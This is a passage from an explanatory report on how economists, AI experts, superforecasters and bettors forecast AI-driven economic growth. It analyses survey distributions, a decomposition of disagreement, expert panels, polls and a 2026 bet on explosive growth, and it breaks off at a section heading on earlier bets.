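Economists' 90th percentile for growth under rapid AI progress is 8.43 percent, so they put the chance of double-digit growth in that scenario below 10 percent. On average they give rapid progress a 14 percent probability, so that scenario can add at most 1.4 percentage points (0.14 × 10 percent) to the overall chance of double-digit growth.

The pooled distributions give more exact figures.

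| Pooled probability of growth above 10% a year | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Economists put the chance of double-digit growth in the late 2040s at 0.9 percent. They give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and double-digit growth a 5.0 percent chance if progress is rapid, so that scenario contributes 0.7 points of the total. Slow and moderate progress contribute the rest. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress, but otherwise shared the group's views, would put the chance of double-digit growth at only 5 percent.

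The economists also give a pooled probability of 7.2 percent that output will fall over the late 2040s, eight times their probability of growth above 10 percent. Under rapid AI progress, the two probabilities are about equal, at 4.4 percent for a fall and 5.0 percent for such growth.

The other groups' unconditional figures are lower than their conditional answers imply. AI experts give rapid progress a 16.1 percent probability and double-digit growth under it 10.4 percent, which implies a 1.7 percent chance of such growth before counting slower progress, but their unconditional figure is only 1.4 percent. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for superforecasters and 1.3 percent for the public, also above the figures in the table. The survey is better read as showing that every group sees a roughly 1 to 2 percent chance of double-digit growth.

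### What the curves and the cap hide

Nobody in the survey directly gave a probability of growth above 10 percent. Karger and colleagues inferred it by fitting a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to each person's three answers. The typical economist's answers for the late 2040s under rapid progress are 1.0, 3.5 and 7.0 percent. A normal curve fitted to these puts about 0.4 percent of the probability above 10 percent growth. But the 7.0 percent answer means only that the economist saw a 10 percent chance of growth above that rate. That probability could lie entirely just above 7 percent growth or mostly above 20 percent.

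Normal curves are especially bad at representing a small chance of explosive growth. Someone who gives explosive growth a 5 percent probability, and otherwise expects an ordinary economy, can report an ordinary 90th percentile. A normal curve fitted to their percentiles then gives explosive growth almost no probability. This may be why the unconditional figures are too low.

The typical 0.4 percent is far below the pooled 5.0 percent because a minority of economists expect much more growth. A quarter of economists put their 90th percentile for growth in this period at 10 percent or higher. Among AI experts, a quarter gave a median forecast of at least 10 percent, so each of them gives double-digit growth at least a 50 percent chance under rapid progress. If everyone counted equally, these people alone would bring the AI experts' pooled probability to at least 12.5 percent. The published figure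 is 10.4 percent, perhaps because the researchers removed inconsistent answers and gave less weight to people who thought rapid progress unlikely.

The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they measured the spread of the forecasts, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. A forecast of 50 percent growth then counts the same as one of 10 percent, which makes the average growth forecast and the disagreement look smaller than they are. Karger and colleagues write that the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile reaches the cap in both periods, but this can't be true for the late 2020s if only 3.5 percent of the probability is above 10 percent.

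The survey covered five-year averages and left out 2030–2044. The chance of at least one year of double-digit growth by 2050 must therefore be higher than the chance of double-digit average growth in 2045–2049, but the survey results aren't enough to calculate the difference.

### Cunningham's compilation

Some forecasts outside the survey are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30 percent or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Doubling every year would mean annual growth of 100 percent.

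In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham tabulates how much growth each forecaster attributes to AI. The early entries include 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs in March 2023 and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek two months later. Cunningham separates AI insiders from economists and institutions. According to Asterisk, almost all the economists expect AI to have an effect below 3 percent a year, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases 30 percent.

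Cunningham concludes that the two groups disagree about AI rather than economics. He thinks they differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and less over its current economic effects, how fast firms will adopt it, or how easily its output can replace human work.

Some well-known forecasts fit this explanation. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year covers AI close to what existed in 2023, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, so both could be right. But each growth forecast combines a view about AI with a view about its effects, so comparing forecasts doesn't reveal which view causes the disagreement. To find out, researchers have to ask people on both sides about the same future AI, as Karger and colleagues did.

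### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues measured disagreement with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They compared two scenarios, rapid progress and slow and moderate progress combined, and split the variance in growth forecasts into four parts. Two parts come from each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and about growth within it. The other two come from differences between people on the same two questions.

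Ana and Ben are two imaginary forecasters who both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress. In the table's first case, they disagree about the chance of rapid progress. In the second, they disagree about how much growth it would bring. In the third, they again disagree about its chance, but its effect on growth is much smaller.

| | Chance of rapid progress (Ana, Ben) | Growth if rapid (Ana, Ben) | Average growth forecast (Ana, Ben) | Variance from disagreement about AI | Variance from disagreement about growth |
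|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different odds, large effect | 40%, 10% | 8%, 8% | 4.4%, 2.6% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Same odds, different effects | 25%, 25% | 8%, 4% | 3.5%, 2.5% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Different odds, small effect | 40%, 10% | 3%, 3% | 2.4%, 2.1% | 0.02 | 0 |

The variance from disagreement about AI is

(growth if rapid − growth otherwise)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities

Ana's 40 percent and Ben's 10 percent are each 15 points from their average of 25, so the variance of their probabilities is 0.15², or 0.0225. If rapid progress adds six points to growth, their disagreement about AI contributes 6² × 0.0225, or 0.81. If rapid progress adds only one point, the contribution falls to 0.02, even though they disagree about AI as much as before.

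The economists' forecasts split up as follows.

| Share of the variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

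Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Their disagreement is mostly about growth within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree primarily about the economic effects of very capable AI.

Their written reasons, such as slow adoption and ageing populations, point the same way, because they depended little on the AI scenario.

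### How far the result goes

Economists gave widely varying probabilities to rapid AI progress, so the 0.3 percent doesn't mean that they agree about AI. Their disagreement hardly affects the variance because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, as in the last row of Ana and Ben's table.

Even if the economists had disagreed about AI as much as possible, with 14 percent certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen, that disagreement would have explained only about 5 percent of the variance, assuming the same growth forecasts. That is less than a third as much as their disagreement about growth explains. For their actual disagreement about AI to matter as much as their disagreement about growth, rapid progress would have to add roughly seven percentage points to growth. The decomposition therefore mainly confirms that these economists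 expect better AI to add little to growth. It can't show what people would disagree about if they expected a large effect.

Some of the 16.1 percent also has little to do with very capable AI. About 10.5 points come from disagreement about growth under slow or moderate AI progress, and only 5.6 points from disagreement about growth under rapid progress. Economists can disagree about growth under slow AI progress because they expect different trade policies or levels of immigration. The combined slow-and-moderate scenario also includes some disagreement about AI, since one economist may expect mostly slow progress and another mostly moderate. But growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between those two scenarios, so this probably accounts for about 1 percent of the variance. Even 5.6 points is many times larger than 0.3, so the conclusion holds for this group.

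A harder problem is that each scenario covers many kinds of AI, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different robots or different costs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cutting the cost of a digital worker from $150,000 to $15,000 raises growth from about 6 to 30 percent. The survey required only that AI cost no more than a human professional, so both costs could count as rapid progress for well-paid jobs. Economists who assumed different costs would be disagreeing about technology, but the decomposition would count this as disagreement about economics.

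Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting less from robots. This is reassuring about respondents' assumptions on robots, but less so about their assumptions on cost, or on how far AI might advance beyond the rapid scenario, which many AI insiders expect.

### Adding people who expect explosive growth

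Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have included too few people with extreme views about AI. Even its AI experts had a median growth forecast of only 5.3 percent for the late 2040s under rapid progress, well below Amodei's 10–15 percent. The separate expert panel from February 2026 also included 51 computer scientists. A quarter of them expected growth of at least 9.3 percent in the late 2020s under rapid progress, while a quarter of the panel's economists expected at least 4.8 percent.

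Suppose an AI insider gives rapid progress a 70 percent chance and expects it to bring 15 percent growth. A typical economist from the survey gives it a 14 percent chance and expects it to bring 3.3 percent growth. If both expect 2.3 percent growth without rapid progress, the insider's average forecast is 11.2 percent and the economist's is 2.4 percent.

The economist's forecast would rise from 2.4 to 3.0 percent if the economist adopted only the insider's odds of rapid AI progress, and to 4.1 percent if the economist adopted only the insider's view of what that progress would do. Added together, these two increases make up a quarter of the gap between their forecasts. The other three-quarters appears only when the economist adopts both views, because a high chance of rapid progress raises the forecast most for someone who expects it to transform the economy.

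Both Cunningham and Karger's team may therefore be partly right, since they studied different people. Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, who differ on both questions. Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement within each group, and the economists in their study mostly expect little from AI even if it advances quickly. Still, changing only the economist's view of AI closes just 6 percent of the gap, which is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about AI and not economics.

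### Weak arguments and different starting points

An August 2026 essay in Asterisk offers a more general explanation. Its author, who doubts that growth will explode, has debated the subject for years and finds that both sides still use the same arguments about bottlenecks and adoption. He thinks these arguments are too weak to persuade either side, so people keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

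This can happen even when everyone responds correctly to the evidence. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 2 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the first should move to 4 percent and the second to 67 percent, which widens the gap between them from 48 to 63 percentage points. If the evidence were instead a hundred times as likely if explosive growth is coming, they should move to 67 and 99 percent, much closer together.

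The essay cites two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute to support this explanation. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts ended further apart on the chance of growth above 15 percent, even though they had exchanged arguments and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

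That follow-up was about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and growth was a side issue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the project's arguments.

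The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also agreed about what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Like the economists forecasting growth, the two groups disagreed much more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it would exist.

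The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted could predict the future. Similarly, in the debate about growth, one side starts from 150 years of steady 2 percent growth and the other from models in which machines do all the work. People who predict a break with the past have to rely partly on theory, because there is no past example of what they predict.

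Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. The answer to one of the best questions would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects didn't seem to be a strong test either. These results concern catastrophe, and economic data should be more informative about growth. But the results suggest that people who agree about the next few years can still disagree about the rest of the century.

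Asterisk's explanation is plausible but hard to test. It is partly circular, as the essay notes, because an argument that changes nobody's mind is weak almost by definition. It also doesn't show whose starting beliefs are better. But it fits the decomposition well, because a belief that economies change slowly would lower growth forecasts in every AI scenario.

### What 2026 adds

AI became much more capable in 2026, and forecasters began to take faster progress more seriously early that year. On the February panel, the median economist gave slow progress a 25 percent chance, compared with 38 percent in the main survey. But this shift makes little difference to growth forecasts like those in the survey. Even ruling out slow progress, and dividing its probability proportionally between the other two scenarios, would raise the economists' average forecast for the late 2020s only from 2.5 to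 2.8 percent. Rapid progress would then have a 23 percent chance, and its contribution to the chance of double-digit growth in the late 2040s would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

Official US data up to 2025 show no sign of a boom. Karger and colleagues report that over five years GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year, labour productivity by 1.9 percent and TFP by 1.0 percent. Five-year averages respond slowly, since an extra percentage point of growth in the latest year raises them by only 0.2 points. They can therefore rule out a large boom that began several years ago, but not one that is just starting.

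The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Other studies found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable and that wages hadn't fallen in the most exposed sectors. In August 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years.

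Sceptics can reasonably see this as support for their view that capable AI takes a long time to change an economy. Customer service is a good example because it is one of the jobs AI seemed best suited to take over. There may also be too little demand for what AI produces. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much it could raise productivity, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

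People who expect explosive growth can reply that they didn't expect it yet. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues differ little before 2028, and they start in mid-2026 with AI involved in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Even large savings on such a small share would be hard to see in national statistics.

One ordinary year should change a forecaster's mind only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI should already add one percentage point to growth this year if fast growth is coming, and nothing if it isn't. One point is about as much as the Bennett School of Public Policy credits to broadband in the late 1990s. Suppose also that growth varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. No extra growth this year would then be only 1.25 times as likely if fast growth isn't coming as if it is. Someone who had given fast growth a 20 percent chance should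 lower it to 17 percent.

Several years of ordinary growth in a row would be stronger evidence, especially if AI kept improving and firms used it widely. Three such years would lower the 20 percent probability to about 11 percent, and five would lower it to about 8 percent. If firms hardly used AI in those years, ordinary growth would mainly support the economists' argument about slow adoption, and would be weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the work.

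## Other surveys of economists and forecasters

Few surveys ask economists how likely any particular growth rate is. Most ask whether they agree with a statement about AI or what they expect to happen next, and the answers do not give probabilities for growth scenarios. A 2022 forecasting tournament and a panel of AI experts that began forecasting in the summer of 2025 come closer to providing such probabilities.

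### The Clark Center panels

The University of Chicago's business school polls two panels of prominent economists, one American and one European. In separate Kent Clark Center polls, both titled *AI and Productivity Growth*, the panels voted on the same two statements about the use of AI over the next ten years. The first was that it would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. The second was that it would affect this growth substantially more than the internet had over the past two decades. The American votes seem to date from 2023, since one panellist worked out the two-decade period as 2033 to 2053.

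| | Substantial increase, American panel | Substantial increase, European panel | Bigger than the internet, American panel | Bigger than the internet, European panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 18 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 19 | 21 | 25 | 31 |
| Disagree | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

Of the 77 economists who voted on a substantial increase, 35 agreed, 40 were uncertain and two disagreed. The two were William Nordhaus of Yale and Nicholas Bloom, whose estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find appears in several of the growth models. Bloom disagreed strongly and with the highest possible confidence. He wrote that growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years is far too short for any big invention to change GDP.

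The survey has no definition of "substantial", so an economist who expects growth to rise from 2 to 2.5 percent can agree, and so can one who expects growth of 30 percent. Votes also don't include a probability, so a panellist who is 55 percent sure and one who is 95 percent sure may cast the same vote. Panellists rate their confidence from 1 to 10, but the rating measures confidence in their vote, not the probability that the statement is true. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford, for example, voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained that she was confident the matter was uncertain.

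The panellists also used different baselines for growth. John Vickers of Oxford assumed that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona agreed with the statement because growth would certainly be higher with AI than without it, but he wasn't sure that it would be higher than in past decades. Bloom compared future growth with past growth. If an ageing population would cut growth from 2 percent to 1.3 percent, but AI brought it back to 2 percent, growth would be about half again as high by Vickers's comparison and unchanged by Bloom's.

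Eric Maskin of Harvard, who voted "uncertain", thought AI would most likely lead to a very substantial increase in growth eventually, but that it might take longer than ten years.

Economists can expect AI to affect growth more than the internet did without expecting a large effect. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Steven Kaplan all agreed that AI would have the bigger effect but were uncertain whether it would increase growth substantially. Those votes are consistent if the internet did little for growth, as Richard Thaler of Chicago suggested when he asked why AI should noticeably raise growth if the internet and smartphones together had not.

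In a later poll, the Kent Clark Center asked the American panel about a substantial increase in growth over the next ten years, without the earlier poll's extra two decades. Acemoglu answered that the applications needed for large effects didn't exist yet. Peter Klenow of Stanford noted that stock market investors seem to expect such an increase. James Stock of Harvard said his vote was about national income, which includes corporate profits, and that he was less sure whether AI would raise or lower personal income. An economist who expects the gains to go mostly to the owners of companies could therefore vote either way, depending on which kind of income they considered.

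The votes are good evidence that few leading economists dismiss a noticeable effect on growth. But a panellist could have voted the same way whether they considered explosive growth impossible or likely, so the votes are not evidence about its odds.

### The 2022 tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to forecast dozens of outcomes, including the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster initially said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, widening the difference from fivefold to tenfold.

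Of the polls here, this one comes closest to giving a probability of explosive growth, because it has a numerical threshold, a deadline and a probability. It is less useful for estimating the probability of modest growth. The median superforecaster gave a 97.5 percent probability to a century without a year of growth above 15 percent, but that includes futures in which the world economy grows by 10 percent a year for decades, so it is unclear how much of the 97.5 percent belongs to modest growth.

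The long horizon also makes the numbers hard to compare with forecasts for the 2040s. If the chance were the same every year, the AI experts' 25 percent by 2100 would imply about 10 percent by 2050, and the superforecasters' 2.5 percent would imply about 1 percent. Most people would expect the chance to rise over the century, which would lower both figures. The groups surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a chance of roughly 1 to 2 percent that US growth would average more than 10 percent in the late 2040s. This is partly lower than the AI experts' 10 percent because the tournament counted a single year of growth, while the survey used a five-year average. But the tournament's threshold was higher and applied to the whole world, so its AI experts were probably also more optimistic about growth.

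The superforecasters' record on AI since then is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on when capable AI will arrive, but it weakens the 2.5 percent figure only to the extent that the figure depends on slow AI progress. The sceptics in the institute's follow-up project expected very capable AI by 2100 but still thought the world would change slowly. If the tournament's superforecasters reasoned the same way, faster AI progress would not have changed their answer much.

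### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy, and superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, which is between the forecasts Karger's economists gave for slow and for rapid progress.

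The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match, and the average expert expected 23 percent to choose the rapid one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this figure, the panel's best-known, as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. The institute corrected its own report after a reader pointed out the difference in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, adds that panellists had only three scenarios to choose from and could not answer "none of these", so somebody who expected AI to stop improving had to pick the slow scenario.

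In February 2026, the panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, but their growth forecast was no higher than the one in the main Karger survey.

Expectations rose again in the spring. The panel answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May. One question, about AI's importance in 2040, used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver.

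| AI's impact by 2040 | Silver's example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The average expert gave a 35 percent chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, but a technology can be important without speeding up growth. The American economy kept growing at about 2 percent per person as electricity spread, so level 8 is compatible with growth continuing at its usual rate. Farming did make growth faster, but over thousands of years. An expert could put AI at level 9 because it changes how people live and think, and still expect 3 percent growth in 2040.

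Among people who also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how much AI improved in those nine months. The panellists also expected slow near-term progress. They forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

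The spring survey's AGI forecasts also bear on Davidson's estimate of explosive growth. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 75 percent chance that this happens by 2065, which together imply a 60 percent chance by 2065. Davidson had put 45 percent on a similar kind of AI by 2080. Using 60 percent instead and keeping the rest of his reasoning would raise the chance of explosive growth this century from about 30 to about 37 percent. However, the definitions don't match exactly. The panel's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and at that price few firms would replace workers with it.

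The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's growth forecasts, collected between 16 June and 7 July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The typical expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. These experts expect considerably more growth from capable AI than Karger's economists, whose median for the late 2040s was 3.5 percent, and about as much as Karger's AI experts, whose median was 5.3 percent.

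This forecast gives a 10 percent chance of double-digit growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20 percent in February, so that scenario would add about two percentage points (0.2 × 10 percent) to the overall chance of double-digit growth. In the Karger survey, the same scenario added 0.7 points.

The median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panellists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones. With 5 percent growth in rich countries and 6 percent elsewhere, the world economy would grow by 5 to 6 percent, nearly twice the current rate but far below the tournament's 15 percent.

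Growth figures may also leave out some of AI's benefits. The median panellist thought that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of very heavy users pulls these averages up. GDP counts what users pay, which for most of them is far less, so an economist can expect 2.5 percent growth without thinking that AI's benefits will be small.

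### An 80 percent chance, or 80 percent of people

In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported new Forecasting Research Institute findings that about 80 percent of each group thought life at the end of 2030 would still closely resemble life in 2026. The article doesn't give the wording of the question. Given the confusion over the 23 percent, the 80 percent could be either a share of people or an average probability.

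The share of people who think an outcome is more likely than not can differ widely from the average probability people give it. Suppose 80 percent of people think a familiar 2030 is more likely than not, and the other 20 percent give it a 30 percent chance. If everyone in the majority gives it a 60 percent chance, the average probability is 54 percent. If they all give it a 95 percent chance, the average is 82 percent.

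The institute's survey result is not a probability of modest growth, because the institute asked how the world would look, not about GDP. After four years, an economy growing at 5 percent a year would be 22 percent larger and one growing at 2.5 percent would be 10 percent larger, but a visitor might not notice the difference. The result also extends only to 2030, and in most forecasts of explosive growth, that growth has barely begun by then.

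### Two polls by the Financial Times

On 18 October 2026 the Financial Times published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 54 percent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI within ten years. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. *金融時報調查* (SETN, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, calls this assessment extremely optimistic and contrasts it with earlier warnings about AI's risks to society.

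Broad gains without mass unemployment fit the business-as-usual scenario fairly well. The gains could also be significant without being unusual. According to World Bank figures in the Huxiu article, global productivity grew 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s and would grow about 0.8 percent a year in the 2020s if no major new technology changed the trend. If AI added 0.6 percentage points to that, growth would only return to its 2000s rate.

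The 54 percent, about 51 economists, expect AI's gains to be broad. An economist who expected AI to make the United States and China grow by 15 percent a year without benefiting other countries would not be among them. The poll also does not establish that most economists expect business as usual overall. One majority expects broad gains and another expects no mass unemployment, but both majorities are narrow, so very few economists may belong to both.

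The Financial Times also surveys macroeconomists with Chicago's Booth School. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) summarises the results dated 30 November. The economists expect continued growth, and most commonly expect the next recession to start in 2029 or later. They name a collapse in AI-related spending as its most likely cause.

Firms could spend enormous sums on data centres, earn less than they hoped and stop building, and the economy would shrink because of AI. The usual sets of scenarios omit this path. In them, AI raises growth by a little or a lot, and the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises. Averaging growth over several years would hide the contraction. Three years of 3.5 percent growth, a fall of 2 percent and a recovery of 2 percent average about 2.1 percent a year, which looks like business as usual.

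The FT-Booth answer is also conditional. It covers what would cause a recession if one came, so it gives no probability that AI spending will collapse. Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, adds that such a collapse is hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500.

Over a single year, other forces can easily outweigh AI's effect on growth. The World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost* (2026), published in May, reported that 92 percent of the chief economists surveyed expected greater use of AI over the coming year, but nearly nine in ten expected global growth to weaken. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had driven up energy and food costs. The economists had also become less optimistic about how soon AI would raise productivity.

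### The questions side by side

The last column of the table gives the number and the kind of answer, because a share of votes can look like a probability.

| Poll | Question | Threshold | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Clark Center, American panel | Will AI raise growth in income per person? | "Substantial increase" | Two decades, from about 2033 | Votes: 18 agree, 19 uncertain, 1 disagrees |
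| Kent Clark Center, European panel | The same | The same | The same | Votes: 17 agree, 21 uncertain, 1 disagrees |
| 2022 tournament, in Asterisk | Will the world economy have a year of very fast growth? | Over 15% | Before 2100 | Median probability: superforecasters 2.5%, AI experts 25% |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | How many panellists will pick the rapid scenario? | Best match of three | End of 2030 | Average predicted share: 23% |
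| Expert panel, spring 2026 | How important will AI be? | At least as important as agriculture | 2040 | Average probability among experts: 35% |
| Expert panel, summer 2026 | How fast will advanced economies grow if AI progress is rapid? | At least 10% | 2050 | Typical expert's probability: 10% (median growth: 5%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, October 2026 | Will the world look much like 2026? | None | End of 2030 | About 80%, as a share or a probability |
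| Financial Times, October 2026 | How many G20 economies will gain significantly from AI? | "Many" or "nearly all" | Ten years | Share of economists: 54% |
| FT-Booth, December 2026 | What will cause the next recession? | None | Most common start date: 2029 or later | Likeliest cause: a collapse in AI spending |
| World Economic Forum, May 2026 | Will global growth weaken? | Any weakening | One year | Share of chief economists: nearly 90% |

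## What bets, interest rates and investment imply about the odds

People who bet, lend money or build data centres lose money if they misjudge growth, so their choices may reveal what they believe about it. But these choices also depend on other things, such as what money will be worth in a much richer world. Estimating probabilities from them therefore requires assumptions, some of which affect the result more than the data do.

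### A bet on growth by 2033

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet against explosive growth, and within two days five people had agreed on terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. The comparison uses the earlier peak so that rebounds from recessions don't count.

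According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. In total, the stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, or odds of 4 to 1. The amounts rise with consumer prices, and the losers pay as soon as official figures settle the bet. Nobody deposited any money, so payment depends on the losers keeping their word.

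At these odds, a bettor on fast growth breaks even, on average, if its probability is 20 percent:

0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1 = 0

Anyone who thinks fast growth has more than a 20 percent chance should expect to gain by betting on it, and anyone who thinks it has less should expect to gain by betting against it. So 20 percent separates the two sides' beliefs. MacAskill might give fast growth a 25 percent chance or a 70 percent chance. Moll, who doubts that all the conditions for double-digit growth will hold in time, might give it 1 percent or 15 percent. In a market with many traders, the odds would move until buyers and sellers balanced, but these five people negotiated theirs.

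The odds fix the ratio of the stakes, so the larger sum on Moll and Ho's side isn't a sign of greater confidence. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the bet a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

### What the winnings would be worth

The 20 percent boundary assumes that a dollar is equally useful whoever wins. But people who have become much richer gain less from an extra dollar. If explosive growth made the bettors k times as rich, and the value of a dollar to them fell in proportion, the boundary would move to

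k / (4 + k)

It would be 33 percent for people who expected to be twice as rich, and 50 percent for people who expected to be four times as rich. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices doesn't correct this, because it protects only against inflation. The distortion in the 2026 bet may be fairly small, since the bet settles after a single year of very fast growth, before most of the new wealth would arrive. The distortion is also different for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Such a charity might need money more than ever during an explosion, or the money might come too late.

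The risk of catastrophe also distorts the odds. If AI killed everyone before 2034, Moll and Ho would technically win, but nobody would pay or collect. Bettors should therefore ignore such futures, and the 20 percent applies only to futures in which the bet can be settled. With a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that cancelled the bet, the boundary for fast growth would be 20 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 18 percent overall.

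### Earlier bets

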